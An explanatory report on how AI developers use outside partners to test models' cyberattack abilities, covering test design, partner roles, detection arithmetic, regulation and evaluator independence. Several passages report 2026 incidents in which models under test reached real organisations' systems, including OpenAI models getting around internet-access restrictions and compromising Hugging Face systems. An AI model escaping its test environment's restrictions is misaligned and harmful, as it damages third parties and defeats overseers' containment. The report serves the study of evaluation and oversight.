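# Outside evaluation partners in frontier AI cybersecurity testing

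## What outside cyber evaluators do, and who they are

Before an AI company releases a new model, it measures how well the model can break into computer systems. Some of this is in-house evaluation, which the company's own staff design, run and judge. For the rest, the company uses evaluation partners, outside organisations that build tests, run them or review the evidence. Partners include start-ups, nonprofits and government institutes. The practice dates from about 2023 and still has no settled standards.

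### Why developers measure attack ability

A model that can find flaws in a program can help the owner fix them, but it can also help an attacker. Developers can't tell from the training process how skilled a model will be at this, so they have to test it. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it uses the results to design safeguards (the refusals, classifiers and monitoring that limit misuse of a deployed model) so that it can release models safely.

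Most large developers have written this reasoning into published safety frameworks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, sets out the usual steps. Staff begin with a threat model, which describes who might use the AI model to do serious damage and how. They then choose tests that show whether the AI model could help in that way, and add safeguards where it could. Many frameworks also set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer requires stronger protections.

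Anyone can download and alter the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), staff had to establish whether a malicious user could retrain the models to reach the level that the company's framework labels "High" in cyber or biology. A false negative, a result that misses a dangerous ability, leads a developer to release a model with protections meant for a weaker one. An overestimate delays a release or blocks legitimate security work, but the developer can correct it later.

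### A test run from prompt to score

The basic test is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which the model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden piece of data, the flag. For example, the prompt might tell the model that it is a contractor testing a fictional shipping firm, that a secret string sits in a file on the firm's database server, and how to send commands to a machine on the same network. This story, with its objective, targets and success conditions, is the scenario; the machines, network and software are the environment. When the model writes a command, the harness, which is the software connecting the model to its tools and the environment, executes it, returns the output and records both. If an attempt fails, the model can try something else, up to a limit of perhaps 200 commands. The run counts as a success if the model finds the string within that limit. Four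 successes in twenty runs give a score of 20%.

Real challenges work much like this. Irregular, a commercial firm that supplies tests to several developers, gives the model a goal, details of the environment, instructions for using its tools and a limited number of interactions. A run succeeds if the flag, usually a long random string, appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or its own answers. No expert has to judge the result, and Irregular treats this objectivity as a design principle. But a pass or fail result doesn't show how close a failed run came, so testers sometimes grade the attempt. Irregular sometimes gives a model an impossible task and grades the techniques it uses, according to Vanguardia's *¿Cómo se prueban de forma segura los modelos de IA ‘sobrehumanos’?* (2026), a New York Times story in Spanish translation.

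A single CTF may test one skill. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where a model can attempt a multi-step attack, using what it learned at one stage in the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built two ranges, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing power available during an attempt, so multiplying the budget by the same factor brought roughly the same gain each time. The researchers saw no plateau.

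A score therefore depends on the test setup as well as the model. In the invented example, the model scored 20% with a particular prompt, a particular set of tools and a limit of 200 commands, and it might have scored 40% with a higher limit. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. If elicitation was poor, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

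Testers often switch safeguards off for the same reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of its released models in real time and block work such as malware development. With these classifiers on, a model might fail a test only because a classifier blocked it. Cyber evaluators therefore receive models with reduced safeguards. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside cyber and biology testers try the model both with and without safeguards, which shows what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards block.

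### Three jobs that an outside body may do

A partner may supply the environment, run the test, or review evidence that the developer has already gathered.

When an outside partner supplies the test environment, the developer still controls most of the experiment. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) reports how an experimental version of the company's Gemini 2.0 Flash model did on 50 challenges. Irregular says the researchers used its platform, but the framework and conclusions are DeepMind's. Anthropic says buying environments and scenarios from partners gives it more variety than it could build alone.

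AISI's work is an example of a partner running the test. In an account of outside tests of its models, OpenAI (2026) describes an evaluation for which it supplied only the model. AISI tested the model on its own ranges, set limits on what it could attack, allowed internet access and turned off the classifiers that would have interfered.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its experiment because it judged that few organisations outside the major laboratories had the equipment or expertise to repeat it. The experiment involved retraining the models at large scale to bring out the worst they could do. Over several weeks, OpenAI sent the assessors its method and the records of its test runs, and they returned recommendations. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others. Assessors can identify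 weak methods and unsupported conclusions through this kind of review, but would have difficulty finding an ability that the developer's own runs never brought out.

OpenAI sorts its outside work differently, into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists try their own tasks on a model and rate how helpful it is (OpenAI's examples are biological). It has no separate category for supplying an environment, which may be the job that most often causes confusion, because the partner's name can become attached to a result the partner did not produce.

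One engagement can also combine these jobs. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached the systems of real organisations during tests in environments built by Irregular. The disclosures that followed gave more detail than usual about who had done what. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the firm as saying that the incidents at all three developers came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". But Anthropic wrote the prompt telling its model that it had no internet access, and it counts the tests among those that it regularly runs before release, while OpenAI describes Irregular as running the tests of its models. Irregular therefore seems to have played different roles for at least two of its customers.

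The division of work between partner and developer matters whenever someone calls a result independent. If the partner built the environment but the developer supplied the prompt and the harness, the developer still controlled how fully the test drew out the model's abilities. A harness that loses track of long tasks will lower the score even if the environment is impartial. Handing everything to the partner removes that problem, but an outside team with a few days and an unfamiliar model may also draw out its abilities poorly. Readers need to know who wrote the prompt, whose harness was used, who chose the model version and who read the records afterwards.

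Outside cyber testing is usually better described as evaluation than as an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or the organisation behind it, and verification as confirming that a particular claim is true. An assessment may involve either or both. The paper reserves "audit" for a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims against evidence. A partner that runs a set of capture-the-flag challenges has evaluated a model but verified very little about the company. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers and places the best of current practice at the lowest.

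### The main partners

Irregular is the commercial firm that appears most often in developers' accounts of cyber testing. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026), Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs, and it was worth $450 million when it announced an $80 million funding round in September 2025. The company is small, with about 35 employees according to Globes and about 45 according to Vanguardia. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government among those the company has worked with.

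Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026) that before a release it typically runs thousands of simulations or more on the new model and at least one baseline model, and that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to do this. The baseline is meant to show how much the new model adds to what was already possible. Irregular then recommends safeguards against misuse. Vanguardia describes tests that last days or weeks, depending on the model and the type of test.

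METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit best known for estimating the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI models can complete. Its recent role in cyber testing has been closer to review. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially set at eight weeks. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts and allowed staff to share confidential information.

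Governments have their own institutes. AISI builds and runs cyber ranges. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026), the Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, and it still has no permanent basis in law. CAISI has partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

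### From GPT-4 to late 2026

The early work was informal. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to ARC Evals, the team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen tasks). It also never had access to the final version, which OpenAI had improved in ways relevant to the abilities being tested. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. METR has since said that nobody should call the work an audit.

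By 2025, developers were including partners' cyber results in system cards, the documents that report their tests of a model at release. The card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini cites an assessment by Irregular, which found that the models showed some strategic planning. Given a target's source code, they occasionally built their own copy to practise on. At other times they found information they needed to get further and then ignored it. They could not solve the hard challenges, and Irregular concluded that neither model posed a significant risk as an offensive tool. DeepMind's figures from the same year are similar. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including 4 of the 28 rated medium and 1 of the 12 rated hard.

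Those results are now out of date. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that some later models had mostly saturated the firm's existing tasks, including the hard ones. A test that nearly every model passes no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. Irregular responded with longer scenarios that imitate a whole operation. Its *FrontierCyber* (2026) benchmark goes further, using real systems with their ordinary defences in place, no planted weaknesses, and no hints about where to look. As tests become more like real attacks, they also become harder to contain. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the summer's incidents, and by 31 August had resumed them under new practices for partners.

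Governments have so far kept to voluntary measures. In August 2026 the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking ability, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The official she quotes did not say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. In October federal agencies led by CISA and the NSA recommended independent testing and stronger controls on test environments, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

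Developers have begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have access to internal systems and staff over a longer period. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) describes six METR employees with Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Under the plans described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), the four will examine alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and the safeguards around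 the models. Their brief does not include building and running simulated attacks, for which OpenAI still depends on partners such as Irregular and AISI.

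## Deciding what to test outside the company

A large developer can measure much of a model's attack ability with its own staff. Outside testing costs money, takes time, and gives other people access to an unreleased model. Developers' safety frameworks mostly leave the choice to the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of them. Anthropic's provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind uses external evaluations "as appropriate". This wording gives little help to a manager who has a fixed budget and a release date and needs to know what a partner would add to a particular test. Some of the usual reasons for using a partner are much stronger than others.

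### What a partner can add

An outside partner may have specialist skill that the developer lacks, because people who train language models may never have practised attacking a computer network. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, gives examples of suitable qualifications for an evaluation team. They include a doctorate or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, authorship of a widely used test, and three years' work in a directly relevant field. A large company can hire such people, so the case for hiring a partner for its skill is strongest for smaller developers, and for narrow fields such as industrial control systems, where a company may need an expert for only a few weeks a year.

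Skilled outside evaluators are also scarce. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), only a handful of well-resourced organisations have the expertise and computing infrastructure to carry out rigorous external evaluations. Developers that use outside evaluators are therefore likely to share the same few partners, and a fault at one partner can affect several developers at once, as the fault in Irregular's environments did in 2026. For some jobs the developer has the scarcer skill, which is why OpenAI retrained gpt-oss itself and asked outsiders only to review the work.

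Partners with their own environments and staff can also take on some of the testing near a release, when a developer has to test a nearly finished model for several kinds of risk in a short time. The number of runs can be very large. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cyber evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access.

But a new partner also creates work for the developer's staff, who have to arrange access, explain how the model uses its tools, answer questions and read the results. Charnock and colleagues raise the same problem with embedded evaluators, whose assessments take up staff time on both sides and may displace other work. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, to cover design, debugging, running and analysis, whereas Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for its pre-release runs. A partner can work that fast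 only if it has built the environments and connected them to the developer's systems well beforehand. A developer that lacks testing capacity is therefore better served by a standing contract than by bringing in a new partner two weeks before launch.

For finding dangerous abilities, the main reason to use an outside partner is that it may think of scenarios the developer wouldn't. Anthropic says partners offer "environments and scenarios more diverse than we could build alone", and its own testing history makes this plausible. It began in February 2025 by running Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. It added other benchmarks as they came out, including CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measure whether a model can find new vulnerabilities. Developers that rely on benchmarks like these are all limited to testing what the benchmarks happen to include.

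OpenAI says outside assessors protect it against blind spots and "self-confirmation". A team that expects a model to be weak at some kind of attack may stop looking once its first few tests support that view. Outsiders with other expectations might keep testing, but only if they have some freedom to choose what they test. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. If the developer instead writes a detailed specification and pays a partner to build it, the partner will produce scenarios the developer has already thought of.

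A developer can check what a contract adds by comparing the partner's scenarios with its own. Twenty more challenges against web servers add little if the company already runs fifty, but a scenario in which the model starts with an ordinary employee's account, or has to work unnoticed for days, could add a lot. Ziosi and colleagues identify a larger gap, which is that developers often pay too little attention in their assessments to how much a model raises a human user's abilities, including in cyber offence. Measuring this requires a study in which some people attempt an attack with the model and others without it, rather than a capture-the-flag run in which the model acts alone. Such studies are slow and expensive, and qualified participants are hard to find. A partner that already has access to security professionals could run such a study more easily than most developers could.

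### Tests the model hasn't seen

If a challenge or its solution was in a model's training data, the model may pass from memory. Keeping tests private protects against this, and both outside partners and developers can do it. The EU code lists ordinary precautions, such as keeping training and test data apart and respecting canary strings, which are unique markers that test authors put in their files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. An outside partner adds some assurance because the people assembling the training data never hold the tasks.

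That assurance weakens each time the test is used. If the model runs on the developer's servers, every attempt sends the text of the challenge there, and a successful attempt leaves a worked solution in the records. If those records end up in training data, the next model will have been trained on the test. The code therefore bars developers that sign it from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. OpenAI offers some testers "zero-data retention", which means it keeps no record of their sessions.

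Keeping no records makes it harder to catch problems during a test, as became clearer in 2026. Anthropic says that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal sooner that its models were reaching the internet. A developer that keeps no record of a test can't monitor it this way. The partner can do the monitoring instead, or it can let the developer keep records for safety purposes and exclude them from training. The two sides have to agree on the arrangement before the first run.

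Prior exposure to a test usually raises a model's score, so it is unlikely to explain why the test missed an ability. Unseen tests matter more when a developer compares models and wants to know whether a higher score reflects greater skill. A developer mainly worried about missing an ability learns more from an unfamiliar kind of scenario than from a secret version of a familiar one.

### Credibility

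Brundage and colleagues say that third parties are right to be sceptical of companies testing their own products, or "checking their own homework", given how this has worked out in other industries. They think public disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An independent expert who has seen the confidential material can give outsiders a conclusion they couldn't reach themselves. OpenAI also lists trust among its reasons for inviting outside testers.

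An outside result deserves less trust the more the developer could shape it. Brundage and colleagues say developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information. Ziosi and colleagues describe earlier research on audits of AI systems, which found that many supposedly external assessments were hybrids in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto the publication of negative results. Such an assessment may still teach the developer something, but it gives the public little more assurance than the developer's own claims would.

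Credibility and detection also require different tests. A partner should repeat the developer's test as closely as possible to confirm a figure that critics doubt, but use a different test to look for abilities the developer missed. If the contract specifies only "independent testing", the developer may get the wrong kind. A sensible rule is to seek outside confirmation of any result that the developer will cite publicly as a reason for release, such as a finding that the model is below a capability threshold. Tests that engineers use to track weekly progress don't need outside confirmation.

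### The case for testing in-house

A developer's own staff start with deeper access to its models than outside partners do. Evaluation teams may need access to a model's internal signals, its unedited written reasoning, or a version trained to answer every request. In-house researchers can usually get these by asking colleagues, while a partner has to negotiate for them. According to Charnock and colleagues, most outside evaluations have tested models through an API, an interface that lets users send requests without direct access to the model. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that tests based only on a model's outputs detect fewer risks than tests with deeper access.

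In-house staff should also be better at elicitation. They have worked with the model throughout its development and know which instructions it follows reliably and which tools it handles badly. If the model keeps failing because of how the harness displays files, they may recognise the problem from an earlier version and fix it. An outside team that sees the same failures might conclude that the model can't do the task. Ziosi and colleagues point out that small differences in prompting can change results a good deal. In-house teams write poor prompts too, but they have more time to notice them.

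Tests are also easier to repeat in-house. An in-house team can run the same challenges on every intermediate version of a model to see when an ability first appears, and can rerun a test the same day if a bug spoils it. A partner may see only one or two versions, and the developer may keep changing the model after the partner has finished, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Early warning during training therefore has to come mainly from in-house tests.

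The remaining argument for testing in-house is security, because each outside organisation that can use an unreleased model, especially one without safeguards, gives thieves another target. The EU code requires outside evaluators to have suitable information security and developers to weigh the risks of giving deeper access. A developer and its partner also have to reconcile their assumptions. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access when they did, and it attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

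However, keeping a test in-house doesn't make it safe. Charnock and colleagues write that OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 happened during internal testing, when its models got around restrictions on internet access and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The security argument for in-house testing is strong when the danger is theft of the model, but much weaker when the danger is the model's own behaviour, because preventing that harm depends on how well the test environment is isolated, whoever owns it.

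### How much a second test reduces the risk of a miss

In-house tests are better at pushing a model hard on tasks the developer has chosen, and outside tests are more likely to include tasks the developer overlooked. A simple calculation shows how much the combination can achieve. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability. The developer's tests have a 0.2 probability of missing it, and the partner's tests, which are somewhat worse, have a 0.3 probability. (These numbers are invented.)

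If the two misses are independent, the partner is no more likely to miss the ability when the developer has missed it. The probability that both miss it is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%. Adding the partner cuts the risk of missing the ability from 20% to 6%, even though the partner's tests are weaker than the developer's.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because an ability that is hard for one team to find is often hard for another. Suppose the partner misses 70% of the abilities that the developer misses. The probability that both miss an ability is then 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14%. The partner can still have an overall miss rate of 0.3 if it does better on the abilities that the developer finds, but this doesn't help detect more abilities because the developer already knows about those.

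| Arrangement | Chance that the ability goes undetected |
|---|---|
| Developer's tests alone | 20% |
| With a partner whose misses are independent | 6% |
| With a partner that misses 70% of what the developer misses | 14% |
| With a partner that misses everything the developer misses | 20% |
| Developer alone, after halving its own miss rate | 10% |

The last row is there because the developer could spend the partner's budget on in-house testing instead. If that money would halve the developer's miss rate, hiring the partner is better only if the partner misses fewer than half of the abilities the developer misses. The partner whose misses are independent of the developer's easily meets this condition, but the one that shares 70% of the developer's misses does not.

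The calculation also affects the choice between partners. A firm with a better general record can leave more risk if it tends to miss the same things as the developer. Suppose a second firm has an overall miss rate of 0.2, against 0.3 for the first, but misses 70% of what the developer misses. If the first firm's misses are independent of the developer's, hiring the first firm leaves a 6% risk, while hiring the second leaves 14%.

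Shared threat models are a likely cause of overlap. Suppose both teams assume that an attacker will break in from the internet through a public website. Neither checks what the model could do with a stolen employee account, so if the model is strongest there, both will miss it however carefully they test. Common limits have the same effect. Two teams that each stop a run after 200 commands will both miss an ability that appears only after 2,000. This is a real possibility, since AISI found that performance on its cyber ranges was still rising at the largest budgets it tried. Using the same public benchmarks or harness adds to the overlap.

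The developer can avoid some of this by asking the partner to write its own threat model before seeing the company's, and by letting it use its own harness and limits. But a partner that starts with no information may take days to learn what the developer could have explained in an hour. OpenAI gives outside testers selected results from its own evaluations to show where a model has improved. This saves time but steers testers towards what OpenAI has already noticed. The developer could keep most of the partner's independence and still save most of the time by sharing results only after the partner has settled its plan.

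The 6% figure also depends on the developer acting if either test finds the ability. If staff dismiss the partner's finding because their own tests found nothing, the second test has not reduced the risk. Acting on either result also brings more false alarms, for example when a model finds the flag through an unintended shortcut in a badly built environment. Someone therefore has to examine any surprising success before it delays a release.

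No developer knows what share of a model's abilities its tests miss, or how many of those a partner's tests would miss too, because an ability that both teams missed appears in neither set of results. Some evidence comes from cases where partners and developers tested the same model and got different results. More could come from abilities that users discover after release, if developers checked which tests had missed them.

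The first work to send out is the work where the partner differs most from the developer: tests on unfamiliar kinds of target, studies with human participants, and open-ended attempts to find what the company has overlooked. Someone outside the company should also confirm results that will justify a release. Routine tests during training are better kept in-house, as are experiments that require retraining the model or studying its internals, though outsiders can still review the methods.

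### What the law requires

A legal duty applies whether or not the partner would find anything new. A duty to test requires an outsider to measure what the model can do, while a duty to audit compliance requires an outsider to check that the company followed the law and its own published policies. The audit result depends on whether the developer followed its procedures, so a developer could pass with a very dangerous model or fail with a harmless one.

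As of December 2026, the clearest duty to test comes from the EU. The AI Act sets obligations for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the code of practice offers a recognised way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers outside testing, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has had the power to request information, obtain access to models or recall them only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

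Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires signatories to ensure that, in addition to their internal evaluations, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" of each systemic risk. Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory has to consider. An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and the developer does not control its conclusions. Signatories must also give the evaluator adequate access, information, time and other resources.

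The word "conduct" matters for developers that use partners mainly as suppliers. If a partner builds an environment and the developer runs the tests in it, the developer has conducted the evaluation. On a plain reading, that arrangement doesn't satisfy Appendix 3.5, and neither does an outside review of the developer's methods. A company that wants to rely on a partner's work under the code should have the partner itself run tests and draw conclusions from them.

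Under one of two exceptions, a signatory doesn't need external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the code's full risk process with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. The new model must not introduce a materially different way for the harm to occur, and it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also have no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

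A company's most capable new model will rarely qualify for the exception, because it is usually meant to score higher than the last one. The exception is more useful for smaller models in the same family. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training three models of different sizes at once. If the company can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it will have very little extra work to do on them.

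The other exception covers a signatory that can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It may then proceed without an external evaluation, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few organisations can do this work, developers could often rely on this exception unless more evaluators emerge.

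The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, makes Illinois the first US state to require large AI developers to retain an independent third party for an annual audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Charnock and colleagues quote the provision, which calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit and safety framework requirements begin a year later.

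The Illinois Act requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. This is a lighter duty than commissioning a test. If a company's framework says that it will use outside cyber evaluators "where appropriate", an auditor may have little to check beyond whether the company made that judgement. An auditor could more easily establish that a company had missed an evaluation if its framework promised one before every major release. The Act's effect on testing will therefore depend largely on how precisely developers word their commitments.

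California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already requires large developers to assess and disclose how they manage risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Two newer laws concern outside assessors. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a framework for independent safety assessments. Under the statute's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit in order to develop or operate an AI model. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors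 with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 may still give developers a reason to commission an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That could help a developer defend itself, but the law covers only audits of internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law, so a set of cyber challenges may not count. The White House Accord of 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to test models or audit companies.

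## Choosing a partner and judging its independence

Once a developer has decided which tests to send out, it needs a partner that can run them competently and whose findings other people will believe. It is hard to get both, because the people who know most about testing advanced models have often worked at AI companies and can practise only on models that the companies let them use. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, with possible conflicts of interest and no uniform rules.

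*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. A team that is free to publish its findings may still be unable to continue testing if a company cancels its computing credits.

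The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time for exploratory testing, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator that already has access. It does not address whether an evaluator can get that access on its own terms and keep it.

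### The parts of independence

A partner can be independent of a developer in some respects and not in others, so it helps to check each one separately.

| Part | What to ask the partner for |
|---|---|
| Payment | The share of its income that comes from this developer, and whether any fee depends on the findings |
| Ownership | A list of its investors, and any shares in the developer that its staff hold |
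| Other business | Contracts between the developer and the partner's parent company or affiliates |
| Personal ties | Past employers, close relationships and current job applications of the people doing the work |
| Access | The terms on which the developer can reduce or end it |
| Publication | The terms on approval and redaction |

An evaluation partner's fee should not depend on the result. A fixed fee is better, but a partner that wants the next contract still has a reason to please the customer. That reason is stronger when the partner has little other income. A firm with four customers who pay equal amounts would lose a quarter of its revenue if one left. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small enough for this to matter.

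They also warn about assessors' employees holding shares in AI companies. Assessors often recruit from these companies, and people who leave them usually can't sell their shares for some time. Such an employee could lose more from a damaging report than the evaluation firm would. The firm's owners face a similar problem if an AI company might buy it. Goodfire is one of the four assessors that OpenAI signed up in November 2026, and thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

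The standard warning about an auditor having other business with its client is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Someone who checked only the audit fee would have missed much of this conflict of interest.

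Personal ties are harder to remove because the field is small. Many evaluators have former colleagues at the companies they assess, and some will apply for jobs there. A partner can disclose these ties and keep the people with the closest ties off the assessment, but it probably can't find a full team of experts who have none.

A developer that controls access can influence an evaluator even without paying it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost" (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Even if nobody asks it to, an evaluator may soften a report so that it is invited back.

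Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious. A partner that needs to interview staff should get written agreement that they can speak to it without risking their jobs.

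Control over publication can undo all the other protections, because a developer that can veto a report can suppress its findings without influencing how the partner reached them.

### A commercial firm, a nonprofit and a government institute

Irregular's customers include several of the developers whose models it tests, and its investors presumably expect it to sell more to those developers. Sequoia Capital, which co-led Irregular's 2025 funding round, is also an investor in OpenAI. None of this shows that Irregular has changed a result. An outsider would need to see Irregular's revenue by customer to judge how much pressure any one developer could apply.

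How much the commercial tie matters depends on what the developer wants from the work. If it wants to find dangerous abilities before release, Irregular would be no use to it if it hid them. The conflict of interest is stronger when the developer wants a reassuring sentence for a system card. Irregular's method gives some protection, because a run passes only if the flag turns up in the records. But a firm can still please a customer through its choices about which scenarios to run, how long to keep trying, and whether to call the remaining risk significant.

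METR is funded by donors and doesn't accept payment for its assessments. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. However, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies have given METR access and tokens (the units developers use to measure and sell model use), and that METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In classifying other evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control and provider credits as only partly so. By that rule, METR controls its budget but only partly controls the tokens it uses for its work.

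Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI get their funding from taxpayers, so a developer can't threaten their income by withholding a contract. The developer can still withhold a model where testing is voluntary. Governments also buy from AI companies and promote investment, so an institute may depend heavily on ministers who want a developer to succeed, even if it is independent of the developer itself. When an institute works in classified settings, outsiders may never see the evidence.

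An institute's name on a report doesn't show that it ran the tests. Adan and colleagues found that, in three joint exercises by an international network of ten institutes, the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis, but the published record doesn't show it running a model. The same researchers found that, in twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the infrastructure had at most partial independence. A commercial partner's independence could be similarly limited if it writes excellent scenarios but has to run them on a developer's machines.

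### Can METR check Anthropic?

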